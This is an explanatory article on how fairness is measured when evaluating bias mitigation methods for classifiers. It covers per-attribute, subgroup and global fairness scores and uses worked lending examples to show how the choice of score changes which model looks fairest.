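# Reporting fairness per attribute and overall when evaluating bias mitigation methods

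## Protected attributes, fairness metrics and mitigation methods

Bias mitigation in machine learning means changing a model, its training data or its predictions so that it treats groups of people more evenly. Lenders, employers, hospitals and courts use predictive models to help make decisions about people, and a model fitted to past records tends to reproduce the disparities in those records. Researchers have proposed dozens of mitigation methods, which they usually compare using a fairness score, which measures how differently the model treats the groups, and a performance score, which measures how often it is right. The comparison is harder when several personal characteristics matter at once, because sex, race and age each have their own fairness score and there are several rules for combining these scores into one.

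### Classifiers, groups and subgroups

Most of the evidence comes from tabular data, where each person is a row and the columns hold facts such as income, occupation and age. A binary classifier gives each row one of two labels, one of which is the favourable outcome, such as being granted a loan. The classifier usually computes a score between 0 and 1 and gives the favourable label to everyone whose score is above a threshold.

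A protected attribute is a personal characteristic, such as sex, race or age, on which a model should not discriminate. People who share one value of one protected attribute form a group, such as all women. People who share a combination of values form a subgroup, such as Black women, so two attributes with two values each give four subgroups. Many papers call the group that tends to receive the favourable label privileged and the other group unprivileged. In *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023) use the example of credit scoring, where white applicants are the privileged group.

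### Three rates and three fairness metrics

Suppose a lender has 400 applicants, 200 men and 200 women, and we know which of them would repay.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 200 |
| Would repay | 120 | 100 |
| Would repay, and get the loan | 90 | 70 |
| Would default | 80 | 100 |
| Would default, and get the loan | 10 | 10 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 40% |
| True positive rate | 75% | 70% |
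| False positive rate | 12.5% | 10% |

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable prediction (100 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women). The true positive rate is the share who receive it among people who deserve the favourable label, here those who would repay (90 of 120 men). The false positive rate is the share who receive it among those who would default (10 of 80 men).

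The common fairness metrics are differences between these rates. Here $\hat{Y}=1$ means the loan is granted, $Y=1$ means the applicant would repay, and $A=1$ and $A=0$ denote the two groups.

- Statistical parity difference (SPD) is the gap in selection rate: $|P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0)|$. For the lender it is 50 − 40 = 10 percentage points.
- Equal opportunity difference (EOD) is the gap in true positive rate: $|P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=1) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=1)|$. Here it is 75 − 70 = 5 points.
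- Average odds difference (AOD) is the average of the differences in true positive rate and false positive rate: $|\tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta TPR + \Delta FPR)|$, where each $\Delta$ is one group's rate minus the other's. Here it is (5 + 2.5) / 2 = 3.75 points.

Zero is the best value for all of these metrics. The same loan decisions give a gap of 10, 5 or 3.75 points, depending on the metric.

In the table, a lender with perfect foresight would grant loans to exactly the 120 men and 100 women who would repay. Its EOD and AOD would be zero, but its SPD would be 10 points. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object to statistical parity for this reason, and also because a lender can satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other at the same rate. They propose two alternatives: equal opportunity,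 which requires equal true positive rates across groups, and equalized odds, which also requires equal false positive rates. EOD and AOD measure departures from these criteria.

SPD is useful when the labels may be biased, because it does not depend on them. EOD and AOD measure errors against the recorded outcomes. If those outcomes are past human decisions, such as whom a firm promoted, a model can score zero on both metrics while reproducing the old discrimination.

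A lender generally cannot satisfy equalized odds and statistical parity at once. If a share $b$ of a group would repay, its selection rate is $b \times TPR + (1-b) \times FPR$. If both groups have the same true and false positive rates, as equalized odds requires, their selection rates differ by $(TPR - FPR)$ times the difference in $b$. With the men's rates applied to both groups, that is 62.5% of 10 points, or 6.25 points. The gap vanishes only if the groups repay equally often or if the classifier grants loans to defaulters as readily as to repayers, which would make it useless. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) describes the two goals as generally incompatible.

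AOD takes the absolute value after averaging, so differences in opposite directions cancel. For example, a classifier might have a true positive rate of 80% for men and 70% for women, and a false positive rate of 10% for men and 20% for women. It is worse for women on both rates, but its AOD is zero. Some software averages the absolute differences instead, which gives 10 percentage points here, so a paper should say which version it used.

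The choice of favourable label also affects EOD, because it determines which people the metric compares. Swapping the two labels leaves SPD and AOD unchanged. For one dataset of 30,000 customers, Chen and colleagues list defaulting on a payment as the favourable label, so EOD compares the groups among customers who defaulted.

### Measures of performance

A fairness score is of little use on its own, because a lender that refuses every applicant has no gap between groups. Hardt and colleagues make the same point about equalized odds, which any constant prediction satisfies. Evaluations therefore also need to report a measure of predictive performance.

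Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct. For the lender it is 320 out of 400, or 80% (160 repayers who got the loan and 160 defaulters who did not). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of favourable predictions that are correct, and recall, another name for the true positive rate. The lender's F1 is 0.80. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between predicted and true labels. It runs from −1 to 1 and uses all four cells of the table of hits and errors. The lender's MCC is 0.62. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen deserving person a higher score than a randomly chosen undeserving one. It depends on the scores and not on any single threshold, so the counts above are not enough to compute it.

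Accuracy is misleading when the favourable class is rare. The task in Adult, a census dataset common in fairness papers, is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In the version that Chen and colleagues used, only 23.9% of people do, so a classifier that answers "no" for everyone is 76.1% accurate. On one of their healthcare datasets, where 16.8% of people have the favourable label, a classifier that never predicts that label is 83.2% accurate. SPD, EOD and AOD are all zero in both cases, so a careless comparison could rank these useless classifiers as perfectly fair and reasonably accurate.

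The constant classifier does poorly on the other measures. Its AUROC is 0.5, the same as random guessing, and software conventionally reports its MCC as zero. Its F1 on the favourable class is also zero, but some papers average F1 over the two classes, which gives about 0.43 on Adult, so it helps to know which F1 a paper reports.

Few real methods make a model refuse everyone, but a method can move a model partway toward that, which improves the fairness score while accuracy hardly changes.

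### Where a mitigation method can act

Deleting the protected attribute from the data does not work well as a remedy for bias, because other columns carry much of the same information. Zhang and colleagues show this with a small simulation in which a model predicts an outcome from group membership $r$ (0 or 1) and a measurement $u$ that is higher, on average, in group 1. An ordinary logistic regression puts a weight of 0.7 on each. Dropping $r$ leaves $u$, which still favours group 1. When trained to satisfy statistical parity, the model had weights of 0.6 on $u$ and −0.6 on $r$. The negative weight on $r$ offsets the group difference in $u$, so this correction requires the protected attribute.

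Mitigation methods act on the training data (pre-processing), the training process (in-processing) or the model's outputs (post-processing). In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) name reweighting, adversarial debiasing and Hardt and colleagues' output adjustment as the most widely adopted methods, one for each stage.

**Reweighting** changes how much each training example counts. An example's weight is the share of the data that its combination of group and label would have if group and label were independent, divided by the share that combination actually has. If the lender's applicants are the training data, half are men and 55% of all applicants repay, so men who repay would make up 27.5% of the data under independence. They actually make up 30%, so each gets a weight of 27.5/30, or about 0.92. Women who repay get 1.10, men who default 1.125 and women who default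 0.90. After weighting, 55% of each group repays, and the lender trains an ordinary classifier on the result. The classifier may still predict repayment at different rates for men and women, because the other columns still differ between the groups.

**Adversarial debiasing** changes the training. Zhang and colleagues train two models together: a predictor, which learns the task, and an adversary, which learns to guess the protected attribute from the predictor's output. If the adversary succeeds, the output still carries information about the group. For statistical parity the adversary sees only the prediction. For equalized odds it also sees the true label, so that only information beyond the label counts against the predictor. With $L_P$ for the predictor's loss, $L_A$ for the adversary's and $W$ for the predictor's weights, each training step moves the predictor against

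$$\nabla_W L_P - \mathrm{proj}_{\nabla_W L_A} \nabla_W L_P - \alpha \nabla_W L_A .$$

The first term improves the predictions. The projection removes any part of that improvement that would also help the adversary, and the last term worsens the adversary's guesses, with a strength $\alpha$ that the user sets. On Adult, the method brought the groups to within 1% of equalized odds with little loss of accuracy. The proof that it reaches the chosen fairness criterion is weaker support than it sounds, because it assumes a convexity condition that neural networks don't meet. It also assumes that both models converge, which the paper acknowledges is hard to guarantee in practice.

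**Group-specific thresholds** change the outputs without changing the model. Hardt and colleagues start from any existing score and pick a separate cut-off for each group. Suppose the lender lowers the women's cut-off, so that five more women who would repay and eight more who would default get loans. The women's true positive rate rises to 75%, so EOD falls from 5 points to zero. SPD falls from 10 points to 3.5 and AOD from 3.75 to 2.75. Accuracy drops from 80% to 79.25%.

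Equalized odds is harder to reach because a single cut-off per group must equalize both the true positive rate and the false positive rate. The lender may have to use two cut-offs for a group and decide at random for applicants whose scores fall between them. If only the yes-or-no predictions are available, the lender can flip some of them at random, using probabilities computed for each group with a small linear program. These methods require no retraining, but the lender must know each applicant's sex when deciding and act on it, which US credit law, for example, forbids.

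Free software is available for all of this, but it is not always maintained. In *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects*, Mim, Zohra and colleagues (2025) collected 62 open-source fairness tools and found that developers were still maintaining 32% of them.

### Why results by combination came to be expected

For a long time, researchers checked fairness for one attribute at a time or not at all. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is the best-known demonstration that this is not enough. It audited commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a face as male or female. Existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and a dermatologist settled the skin-type labels. The gaps below are in percentage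 points and are calculated from their error rates.

| | Overall error | Gap by sex | Gap by skin type | Gap across the four subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 8.1 | 12.2 | 20.8 |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 20.6 | 11.8 | 33.8 |
| IBM | 12.1% | 14.7 | 19.2 | 34.4 |

In every row the gap across subgroups is much larger than the gap for either attribute alone, because single-attribute error rates average over subgroups. IBM's classifier got 20.3% of women wrong, a figure that combines 34.7% of darker-skinned women with 7.1% of lighter-skinned women. Its error rate for lighter-skinned men was 0.3%. Face++ had about the same error rate for darker-skinned and lighter-skinned men (0.7% and 0.8%), so nearly all of its skin-type gap was among women, which single-attribute figures would not have shown.

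The European portraits were generally sharper, which might have explained the pattern. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on the South African members alone, whose pictures were of good and consistent quality and whose skin types varied most. The pattern held, with Microsoft's classifier misclassifying 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. The audit is limited by its binary sex labels, which the researchers assigned from names, titles and appearance. It also tested finished products, so it provides no evidence about mitigation methods.

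All three companies released new versions within seven months, with far fewer errors on darker-skinned women. Differences between combinations of attributes still appear in the related task of face search, however. In the tests behind the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), software that British police use produced a false match at one threshold in 9.9% of searches for Black women who were not in the database and 0.4% of such searches for Black men. At a stricter threshold, it produced no false matches.

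## How per-attribute and global scores are computed

When an attribute has two groups, its score is the difference between their rates. But race, age and nationality usually have more than two groups, and most datasets record several protected attributes. An evaluation therefore needs one rule for combining the groups' rates into a score for each attribute, and another for combining those scores into a global score.

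### Attributes with more than two values

Suppose a lender's 400 applicants belong to three racial groups, one of them small.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 160 | 40 | 400 |
| Get the loan | 120 | 80 | 8 | 208 |
| Selection rate | 60% | 50% | 20% | 52% |

Here $r_g$ is the selection rate of group $g$ and $r$ is the overall rate. There are three common ways to score the bottom row.

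- The highest rate minus the lowest, $\max_g r_g - \min_g r_g$, is 60 − 20 = 40 points.
- The lowest rate divided by the highest, $\min_g r_g / \max_g r_g$, is 20/60, or 0.33. The best value is 1.
- The distance of each group from the overall rate, $|r_g - r|$, is 8 points for group A, 2 for B and 32 for C. A paper may report the largest of these or their average.

Subtracting the lowest value from the highest gives the largest difference between any two groups. Duong and Conrad (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Bias for Tabular Datasets with Multiple Protected Attributes*, note that one could instead add up the differences between all pairs, which gives 10 + 30 + 40 = 80 points here. They cite Indrė Žliobaitė, who recommends the largest difference after discussions with legal experts. A sum also tends to grow with the number of groups, so an attribute with six values can look worse than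 one with two just because it has more pairs.

The ratio comes from employment law. A US federal guideline, the 80% rule, treats a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 between a disadvantaged and an advantaged group as evidence of adverse impact. Ratios and differences can give different impressions. Selection rates of 60% and 50% differ by 10 points, as do rates of 15% and 5%, but the ratios are 0.83 and 0.33. The ratio also depends on which outcome is counted. If a lender approves 95% of one group and 85% of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.89, which is above the 0.8 threshold, but the second group is three times as likely to be refused.

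The distance from the overall rate gives each group its own number, but it understates how far a large group is from everyone else, because the group's own members count towards the overall rate. If a group makes up a share $p$ of the applicants, its distance from the overall rate is $(1-p)$ times its distance from everyone else's rate. Group A is half of the applicants, so it is only 8 points from the overall rate although it is 16 points ahead of the other applicants, whose combined rate is 44%.

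### Merging values into two groups

Many mitigation methods and some metrics accept only two groups, so researchers often merge groups (into "A" and "everyone else", for example) or drop the smaller ones from the data. In the lender's case, merging B and C cuts the gap from 40 points to 16 and raises the ratio from 0.33 to 0.73. Dropping group C instead leaves a gap of 10 points.

Merging groups can never widen the gap between the highest and lowest group rates, because the merged group's rate is a size-weighted average of the original rates and so lies between them. The gap shrinks most when a small, badly treated group joins a larger one that does fairly well, because the small group then hardly affects the average.

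Dropping or merging groups is nearly universal on some datasets. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, examined how papers handle the six racial categories in COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida. Of the 59 papers that gave enough detail, 38 dropped some groups, 20 merged some and one kept the data as they were. Two groups remained in 53 of the papers. Only the paper that kept the full data had Asian and Native American defendants as separate groups. The papers date from 2021 or earlier, but a check of papers from 2023 found much the same practices.

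These choices can affect which model looks fairest. Simson and colleagues also took a dataset of telemarketing calls by a Portuguese bank, which nine papers had prepared in seven ways. They trained 13 models on each version and ranked them by performance (F1) and by a score for equalized odds. On average, the rank correlation between versions (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation) was 0.747 for performance and 0.04 for fairness. In one case, the second-fairest model on one version was the second-least fair on another. The 0.04 does not isolate the effect of how papers merged ages into two groups, because some papers used another release of the data or protected job or marital status instead of age.

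Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2023), in *Inside the Black Box*, give a more direct comparison. They trained four types of model on a nationally representative US survey to predict which college students would complete a bachelor's degree. They measured fairness both for each of five racial groups against all the others and with Asian and White students merged into a "privileged" group and Black, Hispanic and multiracial students into an "unprivileged" one. In the merged results, every model disadvantaged the unprivileged group. The separate results also showed that every model treated Black students worse than Hispanic students in predicted graduation rates, with an especially large difference for two of the model types.

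All the mitigation methods in that study required a binary attribute, so they could only target the merged gap. The most effective method, which builds a fairness constraint into training, helped Hispanic students more than it helped Black students. Reporting only the merged score would have made it look as if the method helped "unprivileged" students in general.

Merging outcome classes can also understate a disparity. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) uses three classes built from the Adult census data: low income with low education, low income with high education, and high income. The model's predictions for men and women differed by 4.9, 32.3 and 27.4 points on these classes, and the paper's proposed score takes the largest difference, 32.3. An analyst who merged the last two classes would report only 4.9.

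Across the experiments, reducing several outcomes to two usually understated the disparity, by as much as 40 points, but sometimes overstated it, by up to 16. The overstatements appeared mainly in the accuracy gap between groups, which can move in either direction because merging outcomes changes which predictions count as errors. Merging groups doesn't change which predictions count as errors, so the bias it introduces always makes a model look fairer.

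### Which rate goes into the score

The results also depend on which rate one compares. The rates below are for one of Gándara and colleagues' models, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), before any mitigation. The favourable prediction is that a student will graduate, and the gap is the highest rate minus the lowest among these four groups.

| | Asian | White | Hispanic | Black | Gap |
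|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 89% | 84% | 61% | 60% | 29 |
| True positive rate | 94% | 88% | 79% | 81% | 15 |
| False positive rate | 73% | 65% | 28% | 33% | 45 |

The gap is three times as large for false positives as for true positives. Black students have the lowest selection rate, slightly below that of Hispanic students, who have the lowest true positive and false positive rates. A paper that used only equal opportunity would report a moderate gap with Hispanic students lowest, while one that used statistical parity would report a gap almost twice as large with Black students lowest.

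*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) measures this kind of disagreement in face recognition. The photographs had no demographic labels, so Alsayed divided people into four groups by the first letter of their names. As the threshold for declaring a match rose, the accuracy gap between groups fell from about 17 points to 7, while the gap in false negative rate stayed low. An auditor would find a much larger disparity in accuracy than in false negatives.

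Alsayed also proposes an index that averages, over pairs of metrics, how differently they score and rank the groups, with zero meaning perfect agreement. The index was between 1.10 and 1.14 for one model and between 0.99 and 1.05 for another, which Alsayed takes as evidence of substantial disagreement. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the formula ranks groups by both accuracy, where higher is better, and error rates, where lower is better, without reversing either. In the paper's representative figures for the four groups, all three measures put the groups in the same order from best to worst, yet the formula gives 0.91. Replacing accuracy with the share of wrong predictions lowers that to 0.02. The figures are also inconsistent with each other, since the paper gives 90% accuracy for a classifier with a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 3%, which imply at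 least 95% accuracy.

### Combining the per-attribute scores

We can compare the global scores using a small invented example. A lender has 800 applicants, 200 in each of four subgroups: men and women of race A and of race B. It has a baseline model and three alternatives: model X, corrected for race only; model Y, corrected for both race and sex; and model Z, obtained with another method. All four models approve 45% of applicants overall.

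| Selection rate | Men A | Women A | Men B | Women B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60% | 50% | 40% | 30% | 80% |
| Model X | 55% | 35% | 55% | 35% | 79% |
| Model Y | 51% | 45% | 45% | 39% | 78% |
| Model Z | 55% | 35% | 35% | 55% | 79% |

Since the subgroups are equal in size, each group's rate is the unweighted average of its two subgroup rates. The baseline approves 50% of men (the average of 60 and 40) and 40% of women, so the sex gap is 10 points. It approves 55% of race A and 35% of race B, so the race gap is 20 points.

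The simplest global scores combine these per-attribute gaps. Write $G_k$ for the gap on attribute $k$ and $m$ for the number of attributes.

- The mean of the per-attribute gaps is $\frac{1}{m}\sum_k G_k$. For the baseline it is (10 + 20)/2 = 15 points.
- The worst-attribute score is $\max_k G_k$. For the baseline it is 20 points.

Duong and Conrad describe both scores as one two-step procedure, in which one rule compares the groups within an attribute and a second combines the attributes. Because the two rules are independent, "average disparity" is ambiguous. It could mean finding the largest gap between groups within each attribute and averaging those gaps over the attributes, as here, or averaging the gaps between pairs of groups within each attribute and taking the largest of those averages.

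### Opposite biases cancel in a signed average

The gaps above are absolute values. Some papers instead average signed gaps, for example the privileged group's rate minus the unprivileged group's. Suppose another of the lender's models has selection rates of 45/55/35/45, in the same order as the table. It approves 40% of men and 50% of women, a signed gap of −10 points. It approves 50% of race A and 40% of race B, a signed gap of +10 points. The signed gaps average to zero, although the model has a 10-point gap on each attribute.

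The problem is even worse for signed distances from the overall rate. Weighted by group size, these distances add up to zero for any model. In the three-group example, the distances are +8, −2 and −32 points and the groups' shares are 50%, 40% and 10%, so the weighted sum is 4 − 0.8 − 3.2 = 0.

Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2022), in *Men Also Do Laundry*, found this kind of cancellation in an established measure of bias amplification, which is how far a model strengthens the associations between groups and labels in its training data. Their "attributes" are image labels, such as objects, not protected attributes, but the arithmetic is the same. They trained models on images of handwritten digits, assigned the digits at random to two groups, and used white corner pixels as the labels. One model scored about 0.0 on the existing measure, which suggested no amplification, but scored 0.61 and −0.60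 on two of the individual labels.

They propose taking absolute values before averaging and reporting the variance alongside the mean, so that readers can tell whether the bias is even or concentrated. Absolute values lose the direction of the gap, which matters when a method overshoots and puts the previously favoured group behind. Gándara and colleagues kept the sign for this reason when they compared several racial groups. A paper can do both by giving the signed gap for each attribute and using absolute values only in the global score.

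### Scores computed over subgroups

The remaining global scores start from the subgroups. The simplest, the intersectional gap, is the highest subgroup rate minus the lowest:

$$\max_s r_s - \min_s r_s .$$

For the baseline, it is 60 − 30 = 30 points. A subgroup with nobody in the test data has no rate, so the score covers only the subgroups that are present.

Model Z is a mild version of an example in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017), in which a classifier accepts all Black men and white women and no one else. If the four subgroups are the same size, the classifier accepts half of each gender and half of each race, so both per-attribute gaps are zero, but the intersectional gap is 100 points.

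**The size-weighted score.** Kearns and colleagues' own measure multiplies each group's distance from the overall rate by the group's share of the population, $p_g$, and takes the largest result:

$$\max_g \; p_g \, |r_g - r| .$$

For the baseline, race A makes up half of the applicants and is 10 points above the overall rate, which gives 5.0 points. Men of race A are further from the overall rate, at 15 points, but make up only a quarter of the applicants, which gives 3.75. The score is therefore 5.0. A version for false positives uses the false positive rate and weights each group by the share of the population that is both in the group and truly negative.

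Size-weighted scores are on a different scale from the gaps. A group's distance from the overall rate is $(1-p)$ times the gap between its rate and everyone else's, so its weighted score is $p(1-p)$ times that gap. Since $p(1-p)$ is at most a quarter, the score cannot exceed 25 points, even if a model approves every man and refuses every woman. Here, a score of 5 corresponds to a gap of 20 points between two equal halves of the population.

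The weight exists because the rates of very small groups are too noisy to estimate well. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, object that the weight discounts minorities, who are often the people most in need of protection. They imagine a model that gives the favourable outcome to 80% of the majority and 10% of a minority. If the minority is half of the population, the size-weighted score is 17.5 points. It falls to 6.3 if the minority is a tenth of the population and to 0.7 if it is a hundredth, although the model treats the minority no better. Similarly, in the three-group example above, group C is 32 points below the overall rate but contributes 3.2 points, less than the 4.0 from group A, which is only 8 points above the overall rate.

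The score also depends on which groups are counted. Foulds and colleagues note that the definition can cover subgroups as well as whole groups such as men. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (2018) applies it only to combinations of all the attributes. With that choice, models X and Z both score 2.5 points. If whole groups count too, Z stays at 2.5 but X rises to 5.0, because women are half of the applicants and 10 points below the overall rate. Listing every group takes much more computation as attributes are added. Ten attributes with two values each make 1,024 combinations of all ten, but 59,048 groups if combinations of fewer attributes also count.

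**Differential fairness.** Foulds and colleagues propose a score based on ratios, which extends the 80% rule to subgroups. It is the largest log-ratio between any two subgroups, for any outcome $y$:

$$\epsilon = \max_y \left[ \ln \max_s P(\hat{Y}=y \mid s) - \ln \min_s P(\hat{Y}=y \mid s) \right].$$

The best value of $\epsilon$ is 0, and $e^{\epsilon}$ is the largest factor by which one subgroup's chance of an outcome exceeds another's. The baseline approves 60% of men of race A and 30% of women of race B, so $\epsilon = \ln 2 = 0.69$. The formula doesn't use group size, so the score in the majority and minority example is 2.08 whatever the minority's share. A ratio of 0.8 corresponds to $\epsilon = 0.2231$.

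The score covers rejections as well as approvals, and sometimes the rejections determine it. In a university admissions example from Foulds and colleagues, with two genders and two races, subgroup admission rates range from 69% to 93%, and the log-ratio of the highest to the lowest is only 0.30. Rejection rates range from 7% to 31%, and their log-ratio is 1.511, which is the score.

In the same example, $\epsilon$ is 0.2329 for gender alone and 0.8667 for race alone. Foulds and colleagues prove that the score over all the subgroups is at least as high as the score for any smaller set of attributes, so a limit on the subgroup score also limits the scores for gender and race alone.

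Because $\epsilon$ is based on a ratio of rates, a zero rate can make it infinite, as in Kearns and colleagues' example, where two subgroups receive no favourable outcomes. Foulds and colleagues offer a smoothed version that adds a small constant $\alpha$ to the count of each outcome in each subgroup. If a lender approves none of the 20 people in one subgroup and 10 of the 20 in another, $\epsilon$ is 2.40 with $\alpha = 1$ and 3.04 with $\alpha = 0.5$. The choice of $\alpha$ matters a good deal in small subgroups, so a paper should state its value. According to *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023), later work has extended differential fairness to equal opportunity, false positive rates and equalized odds.

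Recent papers use several of these scores, sometimes under confusing names. *FairRF* (2026), which presents a mitigation method, reports the difference between the highest and lowest subgroup as the "Worst-Case-Scenario", meaning the intersectional gap and not the worst attribute. *APFEx* (2025) has an intersectional gap and a separate score for datasets with several attributes. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) uses measures adapted from Kearns and colleagues, which it describes as measuring overall disparities, and measures adapted from Foulds and colleagues, which it describes as measuring worst-case gaps. But Kearns and colleagues' original size-weighted score is also a worst case, because it keeps only the group with the largest weighted distance.

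### The same models under each score

The table below gives every score for the lender's four models. All figures except accuracy and differential fairness are in percentage points. The size-weighted score covers both whole groups and subgroups.

| | Accuracy | Sex gap | Race gap | Mean | Worst attribute | Intersectional gap | Size-weighted | Differential fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
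| Baseline | 80% | 10 | 20 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 5.0 | 0.69 |
| Model X | 79% | 20 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 5.0 | 0.45 |
| Model Y | 78% | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 1.5 | 0.27 |
| Model Z | 79% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 2.5 | 0.45 |

Model Y beats the baseline on every fairness score, but the rest of the ranking depends on the score. Z has the best mean and the best worst-attribute score. Y has the best intersectional gap, size-weighted score and differential fairness. X has the worst sex gap of the four and ties with Z for the best race gap. X has a better mean than the baseline, ties with it on the worst-attribute and size-weighted scores, and ties with Z on the intersectional gap and differential fairness. A researcher who reported only the mean would recommend Z, which would appear to achieve perfect fairness with a one-point loss of accuracy, while one who reported only the intersectional gap would probably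 recommend Y.

Differential fairness and the size-weighted score can also rank trained models differently. Foulds and colleagues trained classifiers on COMPAS with penalties for different scores, then computed both scores for each classifier. One classifier, trained to keep differential fairness within the 80% rule, reached 0.281 on differential fairness and 2.1 points on the size-weighted score. Another, trained to bring the size-weighted score to zero, reached 0.404 and 0.7 points. Each did better on the score it was trained to improve, and their accuracy was nearly equal (68.4% and 69.0%).

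Those figures use the probabilities that the classifiers assign to each person. When Foulds and colleagues used the yes-or-no decisions instead, the classifiers ranked in the same order on each score, but differential fairness rose to 0.671 and 0.825, and the size-weighted scores rose to 4.5 and 1.7 points. Two papers can therefore report very different values of the same score for the same model if one uses probabilities and the other uses decisions.

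## Why per-attribute and global scores disagree

Every fairness score for the lender's four models comes from the same four subgroup selection rates. The scores rank the models differently because each one omits different information. A mean does not show which attribute has the gap, and a per-attribute gap does not show the variation within each group.

### A mean can hide a trade between attributes

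Model X reduces the baseline's race gap from 20 points to 0 but doubles its sex gap from 10 points to 20. The mean gap still falls from 15 points to 10 because the race gap shrank by more than the sex gap grew.

Whether this counts as an improvement depends on how much each attribute matters. The plain mean weights the sex and race gaps equally. If the sex gap has weight $w$ and the race gap $1-w$, the baseline scores $20 - 10w$ and model X scores $20w$, so X has the lower (better) score whenever $w$ is below two-thirds. A reader who cares three times as much about the sex gap as the race gap ($w = 0.75$) would prefer the baseline.

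The mean also becomes less sensitive to any single gap as the number of attributes grows. With ten attributes, a 20-point increase in one gap raises the mean by only 2 points, and small improvements in the other nine can offset that.

The worst-attribute score doesn't reveal the trade either. It stays at 20 points while the worst attribute changes from race to sex, so the trade is visible only in the separate gaps for race and sex.

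### A group's rate is an average of its subgroups' rates

The approval rate for women is an average of the rates for women of race A and women of race B, weighted by the number of women in each. In general, for a group $g$ made up of subgroups $s$,

$$r_g = \sum_{s \subset g} P(s \mid g)\, r_s .$$

The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so $r_g$ cannot be above the highest subgroup rate or below the lowest. The difference between two groups therefore cannot exceed the difference between the highest and lowest subgroup rates:

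$$G_k = \max_g r_g - \min_g r_g \;\le\; \max_s r_s - \min_s r_s .$$

This is true for every attribute $k$, so the intersectional gap is at least as large as the worst-attribute score and the mean. The baseline has an intersectional gap of 30 points, a race gap of 20 and a sex gap of 10. Model X approves 55% of men and 35% of women whatever their race, so averaging over race doesn't shrink the gap, and its intersectional and sex gaps are both 20 points.

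The argument also works for the true positive rate, with weights based on the people who would repay, and for the false positive rate, with weights based on the people who would default. *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (Morina, Oliinyk and colleagues, 2019) proves the ratio version for all three rates, extending Foulds and colleagues' result for selection rates. *Fairness with Overlapping Groups* (Yang, Cisse and Koyejo, 2020) proves a more general version for quasi-convex measures, whose value for a mixture of subgroups never exceeds the largest value among those subgroups.

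The bound helps check published results. If a paper reports a larger gap for sex than across subgroups, using the same rate and the same people, it contains a mistake or left some subgroups out.

Parity across subgroups guarantees parity for each attribute, by the law of total probability, but the reverse does not hold (*Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*, 2025). In model Z, every group combines a subgroup with a 55% approval rate and one with a 35% rate, so both per-attribute gaps are zero, but the intersectional gap is 20 points. The intersectional gap can reach 100 points even when the per-attribute gaps are zero, as in the example from Kearns and colleagues.

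Averaging can also produce a per-attribute gap when the model makes no distinction on that attribute. Suppose a model approves 60% of race A and 40% of race B regardless of sex, and that 75% of the men but only 25% of the women belong to race A. The model approves 55% of men and 45% of women, a 10-point sex gap, although men and women of the same race have the same chance of approval. Per-attribute gaps therefore depend on the mix of people in the test data, while the intersectional gap does not, as long as every subgroup is present.

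### Scores that break the bound

Average odds difference (AOD) combines the true positive rate and the false positive rate, which weight subgroups differently. A group's true positive rate weights its subgroups by the number of people who would repay, while its false positive rate weights them by the number who would default. The group's combined figure is therefore not an average of its subgroups' combined figures, so the bound can fail.

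Here is an example in which the classifier's error rates depend only on race.

| | Men A | Men B | Women A | Women B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 160 | 40 | 40 | 160 |
| Would default | 40 | 160 | 160 | 40 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 40% | 20% | 40% |

Chen and colleagues compute the intersectional AOD by adding each subgroup's true and false positive rates and halving the difference between the highest and lowest sums. Here every sum is 100, so the intersectional AOD is zero.

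For men as a whole, the true positive rate is (160 × 80% + 40 × 60%) / 200 = 76%, and the false positive rate is (40 × 20% + 160 × 40%) / 200 = 36%. For women, the rates are 64% and 24%. The AOD for sex is (12 + 12) / 2 = 12 points. A paper could correctly report both perfect intersectional fairness and a 12-point gap between men and women.

The bound still holds for each rate separately, since both the true and false positive rates differ by 20 points across subgroups and by 12 points between the sexes. Averaging absolute differences, as some software does, doesn't always fix the problem. Morina and colleagues avoid it by defining their equalized-odds score as a limit that each rate must meet separately.

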